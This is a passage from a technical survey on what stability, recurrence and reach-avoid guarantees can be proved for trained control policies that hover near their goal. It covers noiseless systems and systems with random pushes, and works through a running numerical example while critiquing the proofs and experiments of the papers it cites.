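The formula also depends on V shrinking all the way to zero, which a hovering policy does not allow. A decrease with an error term gives a deadline of the same kind for tolerances that are not too small. In the running example, the inequality |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + 0.05 and a start within 1 of the goal imply

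|x(k)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5ᵏ.

The right-hand side is below 0.12 from step 6 onward, so the inequality proves reach-and-stay for [−0.12, 0.12] within six steps. It does not prove reach-and-stay for [−0.05, 0.05], which requires the exact calculation.

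## What is promised if the state may leave the goal region for a while?

In the running example, the interval [−0.04, 0.04] fails the strict reach-and-stay test because a trajectory can enter it, jump out to 0.0495 and come back. For many tasks, a brief exit like this does no harm. A guarantee that allows exits should limit how far the state goes and how long it stays away.

A state in this interval leaves only if its distance from zero is between about 0.0008 and 0.02. It then lands between 0.04 and 0.0495 from zero, and the next step brings it back to between 0.02525 and 0.03. So the state goes no farther than 0.0495 from zero and stays outside for only one step. It never leaves again, because distances between 0.02 and 0.04 lead to distances between 0.03 and 0.04.

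### Recurrent sets

Shen, Bichuch and Mallada (2022), in *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets*, call a set recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it keeps returning to it forever. The set is τ-recurrent if the wait for the next visit is never longer than τ. In discrete time, a set S is k-recurrent if, for every x(0) in S and every n ≥ 0,

at least one of x(n+1), …, x(n+k) is in S.

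When k = 1, this is forward invariance. For larger k, checking the first k steps from every state in S is enough, because the same check applies again each time the state returns to S.

Every interval [−r, r] with r ≥ 1/30 is 2-recurrent, including [−0.04, 0.04]. If a state's distance from zero is between 1/30 and 0.0495, its next distance is below 1/30, so the state never spends two steps in a row outside the interval. No interval with 0 < r < 1/30 is recurrent, because the trajectories end up in the oscillation outside it. The smallest recurrent interval therefore has a half-width of 1/30, compared with 0.0495 for the smallest invariant interval.

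Recurrence alone can be a weak guarantee. The states from 0.03 to 0.04 on the positive side only also form a 2-recurrent set, although every trajectory that starts there spends half its time on the negative side. An engineer whose machine must hold a position also needs to know where the state goes between visits to the set.

### How far the state can go between visits

Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, bound these excursions in continuous time. Let S be a closed and bounded τ-recurrent set, and let v be the highest speed of the state anywhere in S. Let L be a number such that the distance between two trajectories grows at most like eᴸᵗ. If u(t) is the distance from the state's position at its last visit, then

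du/dt ≤ Lu + v.

The term v is the speed at the point of departure, and Lu limits how much faster the state can move away once it is a distance u from there. Solving this with u(0) = 0 gives

u(t) ≤ v(eᴸᵗ − 1)/L,

or vt if L is zero. The state is back in S within τ, so it is never farther from S than v(eᴸᵀ − 1)/L with T = τ.

With a speed of 0.1 and τ = 1, the bound is 0.043 for L = −2 and 0.32 for L = 2. With τ = 3 and L = 2, it rises to 20. The bound is useful only for short absences or for closed loops whose trajectories do not separate quickly. L must also hold at all the states that the excursions reach, so one needs a rough enclosure of those states beforehand.

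In discrete time, one can compute the excursion directly by applying the closed-loop map F to S up to k − 1 times. For S = [−0.04, 0.04], one application gives 0.0495.

Siegelmann and colleagues also show that, for any τ-recurrent set S, the states that trajectories from S pass through within τ form an invariant set containing S. In the example, [−0.04, 0.04] and its successors together form [−0.0495, 0.0495], the smallest invariant interval. The advantage of recurrence is that nobody has to describe the invariant set, which may have a complicated shape.

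For example, a box of angles and speeds can be recurrent even if it is not invariant. Such boxes are seldom invariant, so Song, Wang and Yang had to replace them with curved sets. Shen and colleagues prove that if the goal is asymptotically stable, a closed and bounded set of any shape is τ-recurrent for a large enough τ, provided it has the goal in its interior and lies strictly inside the region of attraction.

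### When returning becomes staying

For continuous-time systems, Shen and colleagues prove that every trajectory starting in a closed and bounded recurrent set eventually stays there for good if the set has no limit state on its boundary. A limit state is one that some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to again and again, such as an equilibrium or a point of an oscillation. The result holds because a trajectory that kept leaving and returning would cross the boundary infinitely often, and its crossing points would accumulate at a limit state on the boundary.

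This result does not require a stable equilibrium, so it covers a policy that settles into an oscillation inside the set. But it gives no single deadline for all trajectories, and applying it requires knowing that no limit state lies on the boundary. It also fails in discrete time, where a trajectory can jump over the boundary. For example, the earlier cycle 0.005 → 0.05 → 0.03 → 0.005 returns to [−0.01, 0.01] every third step but never stays there.

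Shen and colleagues use recurrence to estimate regions of attraction from simulations alone, without equations for the plant. Their algorithm begins with a large ball around the goal, draws random starting states from it and simulates k steps from each. If a trajectory does not return to the ball within those steps, the algorithm shrinks the ball until it excludes the starting state by a margin ε, then samples again. If the ball gets too small, the algorithm doubles k and starts over. Each such counterexample shrinks the ball by at least ε, so the algorithm encounters at most (b/ε)·log₂ k̄ of them, where b is the ball's initial radius and k̄ is a sufficient number of steps.

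With probability one, the ball eventually stops shrinking, and its interior then lies in the region of attraction. But no finite number of samples is enough to confirm that this has happened. In a test on a system with two state variables, the algorithm used 14 counterexamples and 7,024 samples for a single ball, and 191 counterexamples and 17,481 samples for a union of 50 balls. Shen and colleagues stopped each run once the set excluded every state that had failed to converge in a separate grid of simulations, and a user without such a grid would not know when to stop.

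### A decrease averaged over several steps

The other relaxation keeps a function V but no longer requires it to fall at every step. Long and colleagues take the definition from work by Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard on predictive control. A generalized Lyapunov function is continuous, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and for some horizon M it satisfies

(1/M)·[σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x) for every x ≠ 0.

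Here x₁, …, x_M are the next M states, and the weights σᵢ(x) are non-negative and average at least 1. V may rise for a few steps if it falls enough later.

The weighted average of the next M values of V is lower than V(x), so at least one of those values is too. The same argument applies from that state, so the trajectory keeps reaching lower values of V, at most M steps apart. Every sublevel set of V is therefore M-recurrent.

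The converse also holds if the weights may depend on the state. If V is lower at some step within the horizon, putting the whole weight M on that step satisfies the condition. With such weights, the definition only requires that V be lower at at least one of the next M steps, which a test on simulated trajectories could check without using weights.

The state can move away from the goal between visits. If the goal is an equilibrium and the closed loop stretches distances by a factor of at most L ≥ 1 per step, the state can be at most Lᴹ⁻¹ times as far from the goal as at its last visit. For M = 15, this factor is about 13 if L is 1.2, and 16,384 if L is 2. A finite factor is enough to prove that the goal is stable. Long and colleagues assume in their proof that the distance itself falls from visit to visit, whereas only V has to fall. Starting from a low enough sublevel set of V repairs this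 step of the proof.

A generalized Lyapunov function therefore proves asymptotic stability, as an ordinary one does, so none can exist for a policy that only hovers near the goal. In the running example, the state oscillates between 1/30 and −1/30. When it is at whichever point has the lower value of V, all later states have at least that value, so no weighted average of their values can be lower, however large M is.

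With constant weights, one can even write down the ordinary Lyapunov function. For M = 2 and weights that sum to 2, let

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)·V(x₁).

From one step to the next, W changes by (σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂))/2 − V(x), which is negative by assumption. Long and colleagues propose a sum with weights 1, β, β² and so on, but their condition on β doesn't guarantee that this sum decreases. For example, with σ₁ = 0.4 and σ₂ = 1.6, V may take the values 1, 4 and 0.2 at successive steps. Their condition allows β = 0.1, and their sum then rises from 1.4 to 4.02, while W falls from 4.2 to 4.16.

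The practical gain is that V can have a simpler form than W, which includes the closed loop's behaviour one or more steps ahead.

### Starting from the value function

Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate for V along with the policy. The value function J(x) is the total future cost of following the policy from x, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1:

J(x) = ℓ(x) + γℓ(x₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂) + …,

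where ℓ is the cost of one step. Since J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x₁), J falls in a step exactly when

ℓ(x) > (1 − γ)J(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of present and future costs, so J rises whenever the present cost is lower than this average. For a hovering policy, that happens when the state passes close to the goal. In the running example with ℓ = x², the cost at x = 0.001 is 0.000001, but the average cost during the oscillation that follows is about 0.0011 per step.

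Long and colleagues therefore add a correction to J. Their motivating example is the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with cost x² + u², which the optimal policy stabilizes exactly when γ is above 1/3. An earlier method that adds a quadratic term to J proves stability only for γ above 0.809. With M = 2 and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, this threshold drops to 0.623, and it approaches 1/3 as M grows. However, J is a multiple of x² in this example, so it falls at every step whenever the closed loop is stable. The improvement comes from less conservative matrix inequalities, and a verifier with access to the closed-loop dynamics would not need the extra steps here.

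For trained policies, the candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where φ is a small neural network. A second network chooses the weights for each state. Training simulates M steps from sampled states and penalizes violations of a slightly stricter condition, in which the weighted average must be at most 0.98·V(x). The policy stays fixed. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cart and pole on one graphics card.

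The horizon was M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart and pole. Both tasks begin with a swing-up. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum must first swing back and forth, which makes it hard to find a V that falls at every step. The V that Long and colleagues learned for it sometimes rises during these swings but falls overall. There were no violations in the sampled tests mentioned earlier, which covered 10,000 states for each of three pendulum policies and 1,000,000 for each of two cart-and-pole policies. Long and colleagues trained the policies with standard algorithms and left out a third cart-and-pole policy because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states.

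### What follows if the ball is left out

Trained policies often stop near the goal instead of at it, so Long and colleagues neither trained nor tested the condition inside a ball around the goal. The ball's radius is δ = 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. On a centred cart, a pole at rest about 29 degrees from upright is at the edge of the larger ball.

Suppose the condition held at every state outside the ball, and that trajectories stayed in the region under study. From any state outside the ball, V would fall by at least 2 percent at some point in the next M steps. For M = 15, V would halve within 525 steps, because 35 such falls are enough. Since V has a positive minimum outside the ball, the trajectory would eventually enter the ball. The condition doesn't apply inside the ball, so the state could leave again, but it would return for the same reason.

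So the trajectory keeps returning to the ball, but it need not converge to the goal. The running example satisfies the condition with V = |x| and M = 1 everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.034, yet almost every trajectory ends in the oscillation. Long and colleagues write that their plots for the cart and pole suggest asymptotic stability, but the condition outside the ball is not enough to establish it.

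The condition would still give an ultimate bound by the same argument as for a one-step decrease, but the bound must also cover up to M − 1 further steps between visits. Long and colleagues do not compute this bound, which could be large with M = 20 and a ball of radius 0.5.

All of this also depends on the condition holding at every state, which samples cannot prove. Few samples fall close to the goal, where a hovering policy most needs checking. The pendulum's state space has an area of about 100, while the ring between 0.05 and 0.1 from the goal has an area of 0.024. If the 10,000 samples were uniform, about two would be expected to fall in this ring, and a test of this size would miss it about one time in ten. Long and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying a neural policy together with a learned certificate and learned weights is still too demanding for existing tools.

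### Multi-step certificates with a formal proof

Long and colleagues do have formal proofs for a different set of controllers, which they trained together with their certificates. They followed the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues but replaced the one-step decrease condition with an M-step one. To keep verification manageable, they used constant weights, horizons of at most 3 and controller networks with only eight neurons per layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked that the condition holds and that the next M states stay in the box under study.

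The table gives the estimated volume of the region from which the proof guarantees convergence to the goal:

| Plant | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled from M = 1 to M = 3, while the other two grew by about 10 percent. Each entry is for a separately trained controller, so part of the growth may come from differences between the controllers, and one can't tell from the table how much a longer horizon would help with a fixed controller.

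Verification takes longer with a longer horizon, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. Long and colleagues report that verification time for the pendulum rose from 11.7 to 39.2 seconds. For the quadrotor, verification at M = 3 took more than 5,600 seconds. The fixed policies had horizons of 15 and 20, so verifying them the same way would require bounding many more steps through the network.

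### Turning simulations into a proof

Siegelmann and colleagues offer a way to prove a multi-step decrease from simulations. Their recurrent Lyapunov function is the continuous-time counterpart of the generalized one. From every state x in a set S, the trajectory must be back in S at some time s between 0 and τ with V no higher than V(x). This proves that the goal is stable. If V must be strictly lower, the goal is asymptotically stable on S, and if

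eᵅˢV(x(s)) ≤ V(x)

for some α > 0, with V also bounded above and below by multiples of the distance from the goal, convergence is exponential at rate α.

They also show that V can be the distance from the goal if a ball of radius ε around the goal is excluded. If the goal is asymptotically stable on S, the distance satisfies the strict condition outside the ball for some τ. Their proof needs only a time after which every trajectory from S stays within ε of the goal. A hovering policy whose uniform ultimate bound is less than ε also has this property, so its verifier doesn't need to search for a V.

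In return, the condition outside the ball guarantees that every trajectory from S eventually enters the ball and then stays within

ε′ = ε + v(eᴸᵀ − 1)/L, with T = τ,

of the goal, where v is the highest speed in the ball. This is the excursion bound added to the ball's radius. Siegelmann and colleagues call the result practical asymptotic stability with precision ε′. Their theorem assumes an equilibrium at the goal, but the proof of this bound doesn't use it, so the bound also covers a policy that settles to one side.

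To check the condition, they simulate one trajectory from a state x and use it to cover all starts within a distance r. After time t, a trajectory from any of these starts is within reᴸᵗ of the simulated one. The exponential condition therefore holds at every start in the small ball if, at some t up to τ,

eᵅᵗ(‖x(t)‖ + reᴸᵗ) ≤ ‖x‖ − r.

The left-hand side is the largest final distance, with the decay factor included, and the right-hand side is the smallest initial distance. If S is not a ball around the goal, the simulated state must also lie inside S, at least reᴸᵗ from its boundary. Once small balls cover S outside the excluded ball, the simulations prove the condition at every state there, assuming L is valid and the simulations are accurate.

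The discrete version works well in the running example. Away from the switch, the closed loop halves distances between states. A start at 0.5 moves to 0.2, so the distance to the goal falls for every start within r of 0.5 if 0.2 + 0.5r < 0.5 − r, which allows any r below 0.2. Four one-step simulations, from 0.1, 0.29, 0.67 and 1, cover every state from 0.034 to 1, and symmetry extends the result to the negative states. If the calculation used the steepest slope, 49.5, instead of 0.5, the simulation from 0.5 would cover only the states within 0.006 of it.

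The small balls must shrink near the excluded ball because r must be less than ‖x‖. If all the balls were the same size, the number of simulations would grow like (R/ε)ᵈ, where R is the radius of S and d is the number of state variables. Siegelmann and colleagues make each ball's radius proportional to its distance from the goal, so the number grows only like log(R/ε). This estimate assumes that the goal is exponentially stable, which is false for a hovering policy.

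The number of simulations still grows exponentially with d. Their experiments use R/ε = 70. With that ratio and favourable values for the other constants (no initial overshoot, and α such that λ − α is half of λ + L, where λ is the true rate of convergence), their formula gives worst-case limits of about 100,000 simulations for two state variables and 160 billion for six. An adaptive algorithm that splits only the balls that fail can need far fewer.

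The experiments compare such an algorithm with SOSTOOLS, a program that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions. On systems with two state variables, the new algorithm took 8 to 103 seconds and SOSTOOLS took about one. With three variables, the new algorithm took 50 to 131 seconds and SOSTOOLS took 55 to 633. The new algorithm proved a faster rate of convergence in all six cases. A second algorithm, which searches for the largest region with a given convergence rate, ran on networks of oscillators with up to six state variables.

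None of these systems includes a neural policy. For a fixed neural policy, the main difficulty is likely to be L. If a machine's acceleration depends on its position with a slope of −1,000, L can be about 500 under the usual measure of distance, even if the closed loop is stable. Over a twentieth of a second, eᴸᵗ is then about 70 billion. A measure of distance suited to the machine can reduce L greatly, but finding one reintroduces part of the search for a Lyapunov function.

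## What can be promised when the system is noisy?

Wind, sensor errors and imperfect motors push real machines about at random. Suppose that the running example receives a random push w(k) at every step,

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.05·clip(1000x(k), −1, 1) + w(k),

where the pushes are independent and all have the same distribution. Whether the state can stay near the goal forever depends on whether the pushes have a largest possible size.

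### Bounded and Gaussian noise

If no push exceeds 0.01, the smallest invariant interval widens only slightly, from [−0.0495, 0.0495] to [−0.0595, 0.0595], and every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] is still inside it from step 3 onward.

If the pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, large pushes are very unlikely, but no size is impossible. For any interval [−b, b], the chance that the next state lies outside it is at least q, the chance that |w| exceeds b, wherever the state is now. The chance that the state stays inside for n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the state eventually leaves with probability 1. The controller brings it back, the same argument applies again, and the state leaves infinitely often. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues make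 the same point about any system with added Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set.

It is then false that the state stays within any given tolerance forever. Saying that it leaves infinitely often is true but not very informative. In the example, the state is outside [−0.0595, 0.0595] at about 1 percent of steps when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ steps when the standard deviation is 0.001. A useful guarantee has to distinguish these two cases.

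### Certificates that decrease on average

A Lyapunov function decreases at every step. Noise can make any such function increase at some steps, so certificates for noisy systems only have to decrease on average. A random quantity is called a supermartingale if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. An example is the fortune of a gambler playing games that favor the house.

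Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use a kind of supermartingale that computer scientists had introduced to prove that randomized programs terminate. A ranking supermartingale for a target set is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies, for some ε > 0,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target.

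Each step outside the target lowers V by at least ε on average. V starts at V(x(0)) and cannot go below zero, so the expected number of steps before arrival is at most V(x(0))/ε. Since this is finite, the state reaches the target with probability 1.

In the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, V = |x| is a ranking supermartingale for [−0.06, 0.06] with ε = 0.03. The expected arrival time from a start at 1 is at most 33 steps. The chance that the state has not arrived before step t is at most 33/t, so the certificate guarantees a 90 percent chance of arrival only after about 330 steps. The actual probability that the state is in the target at step 3 is about 97.5 percent. The certificate's bound is loose for the same reason as the step bounds for noiseless systems.

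Lechner and colleagues also give a bound that falls exponentially with t if the state can move only a limited distance in one step. In the example with pushes of at most 0.01, this bound is better than the other only after nearly 4,000 steps.

All of this is about reaching the target. To prove stability as well, Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave the target once it is inside, and their algorithm checks only the decrease outside the target. The one-step invariance test proves that this assumption holds for [−0.06, 0.06] when pushes are at most 0.01. With Gaussian pushes, the assumption fails for every bounded target.

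### Checking the average on a grid

An expected decrease in V is harder to verify than an ordinary one, because there is no simple formula for a neural network's average output over random inputs. Lechner and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into small cells, bound V over each cell with interval arithmetic, and combine the bounds into an upper limit on the average. Sampling the disturbances would give only a statistical estimate.

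They do this at the points of a grid, chosen so that every state outside the target is within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, they use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If L_f, L_π and L_V are such constants for the plant, the policy and V, then moving from a grid point to a state within τ changes the expected next value of V by at most τ·L_V·L_f(L_π + 1) and V itself by at most τ·L_V. The decrease therefore holds at every state outside the target if, at every grid point,

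E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V·(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The steepest part of the policy determines L_π, even if it lies inside the target, where the condition does not apply. In the running example, the policy has a slope of 50.7 within 0.001 of the goal and 0.7 elsewhere. With V = |x|, the steep part gives K = 63, and a proof for [−1, 1] needs about 2,000 grid points. Using the slope of 0.7, which is correct everywhere outside the target, would give K = 3 and reduce the number of points to about 95. With the same ratio per dimension in four dimensions, the steep part would increase the number of points needed by a factor of about 200,000.

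Lechner and colleagues applied the method to two fixed policies that they had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each policy had two layers of 128 ReLU units. One controlled a linear system with two state variables and the other an inverted pendulum, both with bounded random pushes. The state space contained all states where the absolute values of the two variables sum to at most 0.5, and the target contained those where they sum to at most 0.2. For the pendulum, the target lies within about 11 degrees of upright. The search for V succeeded after four rounds of training and checking for the linear system and two for the pendulum.

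These results prove arrival for fixed neural policies. But Lechner and colleagues had trained those policies with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants, which keeps K small. A policy supplied already trained, with a steep switch at the goal, was not trained with that penalty.

### When the system can leave the target

Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, set out to remove the assumption that the system cannot leave the target. Let Δ be the longest step the system can take from any state, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of V. A stabilizing ranking supermartingale satisfies, for some positive ε, M and δ,

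- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M,
- V(x) ≥ M + LΔ + δ at every state outside the target.

The states with V at most M form a core inside the target. By the argument for ranking supermartingales, the state reaches this core with probability 1, from anywhere. When it steps out of the core, V is at most M + LΔ, so the state is still in the target. To leave the target before returning to the core, V would have to climb by a further δ while its average tendency is to fall. A standard inequality for supermartingales limits the chance of this to

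p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ),

which is less than 1. Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that the state leaves the target and returns N times with probability at most pᴺ. As N grows this tends to zero, so the state would eventually stay in the target forever, with probability 1.

The conclusion does not follow, because p only limits the chance that the state leaves the target during a single excursion from the core. After an excursion that stays in the target, the state returns to the core and can leave it again. Over unlimited excursions, the chance that the state eventually leaves the target can be 1.

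A small system shows that this does happen. Let

x(k+1) = x(k) − clip(x(k), −0.1, 0.1) + w(k),

with w uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, and let the target be [−0.7, 0.7]. The longest step is 0.3. V = |x| meets all three conditions with M = 0.3 and ε = δ = 0.1. But a run of 15 pushes of at least 0.15 away from zero carries the state from anywhere in the core to beyond 0.7. Such a run has a probability of at least (1/8)¹⁵ each time the state is in the core, and the state returns to the core forever. It therefore leaves the target infinitely often, with probability 1. Ansaripour and colleagues also derive a finite bound on the expected number of steps outside the target, and this bound fails here for the same reason.

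The three conditions still guarantee that the state keeps returning to the core with probability 1, and that each excursion leaves the target with probability at most p. They also guarantee that in the long run the state spends at least a fraction ε/(ε + LΔ) of its time in the core, because V rises by at most LΔ in a step from the core and falls by at least ε on average in every other step. For the small system, p is 86 percent and this fraction is 25 percent. Both bounds are pessimistic, since the state is outside the target at fewer than one step in a thousand.

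An older certificate does prove that the system eventually stays in the target. As Ansaripour and colleagues describe it, Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016) require V to decrease by ε on average outside the target and not to increase on average inside it. The expected total number of steps outside the target is then at most V(x(0))/ε, so with probability 1 that number is finite. The grid method cannot check this condition because it needs V to decrease strictly at every grid point, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, where it cannot decrease.

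No certificate can prove that the state will eventually stay in the target with probability 1 under persistent noise unless the target contains an invariant set. The state must be unable to leave that set even under the largest possible push from the noise. This limit applies when the closed loop is continuous and the target is closed and bounded. Without such a set, every state in the target would have some chance of a later exit, these chances would have a positive minimum, and the exits would never end.

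### What the stabilization experiments cover

Ansaripour and colleagues assume that Δ, the longest possible step, is finite, which excludes Gaussian noise. For verification, they also assume that the state space is closed and bounded and that the plant and policy are Lipschitz continuous. The third condition on V also restricts the target. V can rise by at most L per unit of distance, so the target must extend more than Δ beyond the core on every side. In the running example on [−1, 1], with pushes of up to 0.01, Δ is 0.56. A target that extends less than 0.56 from the goal on either side therefore cannot pass, although the system settles within 0.06 of the goal. Replacing Δ with the longest step from within the core would relax this requirement, and the argument about excursions would still hold.

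The targets in the experiments are accordingly large. For the inverted pendulum, the angle and the speed each range from −3 to 3, and the target is everything except two strips, each 0.1 radians wide, at the extreme angles. This target covers 98 percent of the state space and includes a pendulum 160 degrees from upright. For the linear system, the target covers 97 percent. The certificates took 44 and 61 minutes to find, and p was 0.97 for the pendulum. So even without the gap in the proof, these results would not have shown that either system settles near its goal.

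In both experiments, training also adjusted the policy along with V, except in the first three rounds, when the policy stayed frozen because this made training more stable. The pendulum passed in round four and the linear system in round five, so neither passed while its policy was frozen. Ansaripour and colleagues explain how to apply the method to a given Lipschitz policy by training only V, but they report no experiment that does this. Three rounds with a frozen policy are too few to conclude that training only V would fail.

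### Reaching the target before anything goes wrong

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, certify a probability instead of a certainty. They want the state to reach the target before it enters any unsafe state, with probability at least p. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V with

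- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state,
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

To reach an unsafe state, V must grow from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p). A nonnegative supermartingale grows by a factor of λ or more with probability at most 1/λ, so the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − p. The decrease by ε prevents the system from staying outside both the target and the unsafe states forever.

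The choice of V strongly affects the probability p that one can prove. In the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, suppose the starting states lie in [−1, 1], the target is [−0.06, 0.06], and every state with |x| ≥ 1.1 is unsafe. With V = |x|, one can prove a probability of only 9 percent, since 1/(1 − p) can be at most 1.1. V = |x|⁵⁰ also satisfies the conditions and raises the provable probability to 99 percent. But just outside the target, this V decreases by only about 10⁻⁶¹ per step, which is far too little for a grid check in ordinary computer arithmetic.

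Žikelić and colleagues trained policies together with certificates for three tasks and report the highest probability they could verify. They compared this with a simpler approach that finds a ranking supermartingale first and considers the unsafe states only afterward:

| Task | Safety considered afterward | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
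| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

A second experiment is closer to the problem of a fixed policy. Žikelić and colleagues trained a policy for each task with only 20 iterations of PPO, instead of the 100 in the first experiment, and tried to certify it unchanged. The search ran out of time on all three tasks. When they let training adjust the policy as well, the search succeeded on two, certifying 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance. They describe the starting policies as unsafe, so the failures may reflect bad policies more than a weak method. Still, a user who may not change the policy can't use the repair that worked on two of the three tasks.

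Like the reach-while-avoid certificates for noiseless systems, a reach-avoid supermartingale gives no information about the state after arrival.

### How tight are the bounds?

Cao and colleagues compare several certificates for this reach-avoid property. One uses two functions, the first to prove that the state stays safe forever and the second to prove that it reaches the target. Under Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, the chance of staying safe forever is zero, so this certificate proves nothing, even if the system is almost sure to reach the target before leaving the safe set. The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues avoid this problem, but they assume a larger set that the system can never leave, whatever the noise, and such a set may not exist.

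Two other certificates in the comparison need neither condition. One of them uses a function h that is at least p at the starts, at most 1 in the target and at most 0 at unsafe states, and requires

h(x) ≤ λ·E[h(next state)] at safe states outside the target, for some λ < 1.

For a single starting state, such an h exists for every p below the true probability, so the bound can in principle get arbitrarily close to that probability. In practice, how close it gets depends on how complicated a function the search can handle. On one system with two state variables, Cao and colleagues verified a lower bound of 15 percent with a polynomial of degree 8, 50 percent with degree 10 and 65 percent with degree 16. The two-function certificate failed at all three levels. A search with small neural networks, limited to ten rounds, found no valid certificate for this system or a second one.

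Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, let the certificate depend on the time remaining. Their function R(x, i) underestimates, up to known errors, the probability of success from x with i steps left. For each i, they compare it with the expected value of R(next state, i − 1). Each comparison may fail by a small amount βᵢ, and these amounts add up. The proven probability for H steps is

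γ − α − (β₁ + … + β_H),

where γ is the lowest value of R(x, H) at any start and α is an allowance for fitting a smooth function to a yes-or-no outcome. An error of 0.001 per step would use up the whole bound within 1,000 steps.

Mazouz and colleagues allow Gaussian noise, show that the reach-avoid supermartingale is a special case of their framework, and state that their bounds are tighter than those of an earlier finite-horizon method. Their method and the more successful one in the comparison by Cao and colleagues both search for polynomials and require polynomial dynamics. A ReLU policy makes the closed-loop dynamics piecewise rather than polynomial, and Mazouz and colleagues suggest handling such cases by bounding the dynamics on each piece.

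### What an engineer may conclude

Two further kinds of guarantee allow the state to keep moving after arrival. A mean-square ultimate bound limits the long-run average of the squared distance from the goal, where the average is over the possible pushes. In the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01,

E[x(k+1)²] ≤ 0.25·E[x(k)²] + 0.0025 + 0.0001.

The last term is the variance of the noise. The same calculation that gave the bound c/α shows that the mean square ends up at or below 0.0035, a typical distance of at most 0.059. The true typical distance is about 0.035.

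This guarantee describes the usual accuracy well but large deviations poorly. It bounds the chance of being more than 0.1 from the goal at a given late time at 35 percent, though the true chance is below one in a hundred million. It also covers only one moment at a time, and a machine that is probably within tolerance at each moment will probably leave it at least once during a long run.

A finite-horizon probability covers a whole run of stated length, and the tools for bounded disturbances can provide one. The probability that a Gaussian push exceeds six standard deviations, here 0.06, is about two in a billion. As long as no push exceeds this size, the interval [−0.1095, 0.1095] is invariant. Over a million steps, the chance of a larger push is at most 0.2 percent, so a state that starts in this interval stays there throughout with a probability of at least 99.8 percent.

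For the example with this noise, the four guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | What holds in the example | What an engineer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the target eventually, with probability 1 | False for every bounded target | Where true, exits end at some point, but there is no date for the last one |
| Reaches the target before an unsafe state | At least 99% for [−0.06, 0.06] | The approach is safe; nothing follows about holding the position |
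| Mean-square ultimate bound | Typical distance at most 0.059 | The average accuracy is good enough; rare large errors remain possible |
| Stays within a distance for a stated time | Within 0.1095 for a million steps, at least 99.8% | The machine is reliable for a mission of that length |

For a controller that hovers near its goal, the finite-horizon probability is usually closest to what the task requires. It has to be recomputed for a longer mission, and it eventually falls to zero as the mission length increases.

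### Leaving the policy unverified

If none of these guarantees can be proved for a fixed policy, an engineer may still have an older controller that is known to work, though less efficiently. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes CALF-Wrapper, a program that selects either the pretrained policy or a fallback controller at every step. It changes neither of them and needs no model of the plant.

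The wrapper chooses between the pretrained policy and the fallback using the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's value at the starting state. If the critic's current value exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the wrapper uses the pretrained policy and raises the reference to the current value. Otherwise, it uses the pretrained policy with probability ρ, which shrinks over time, and the fallback with probability 1 − ρ. In the goal set, it normally uses only the fallback.

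The guarantee depends on the pretrained policy acting only a finite number of times, after which only the fallback acts. The reference can rise by ν only finitely many times if the critic's values have an upper limit, which clipping ensures. The number of random selections is also finite, with probability 1, if the probabilities ρ have a finite sum over all steps.

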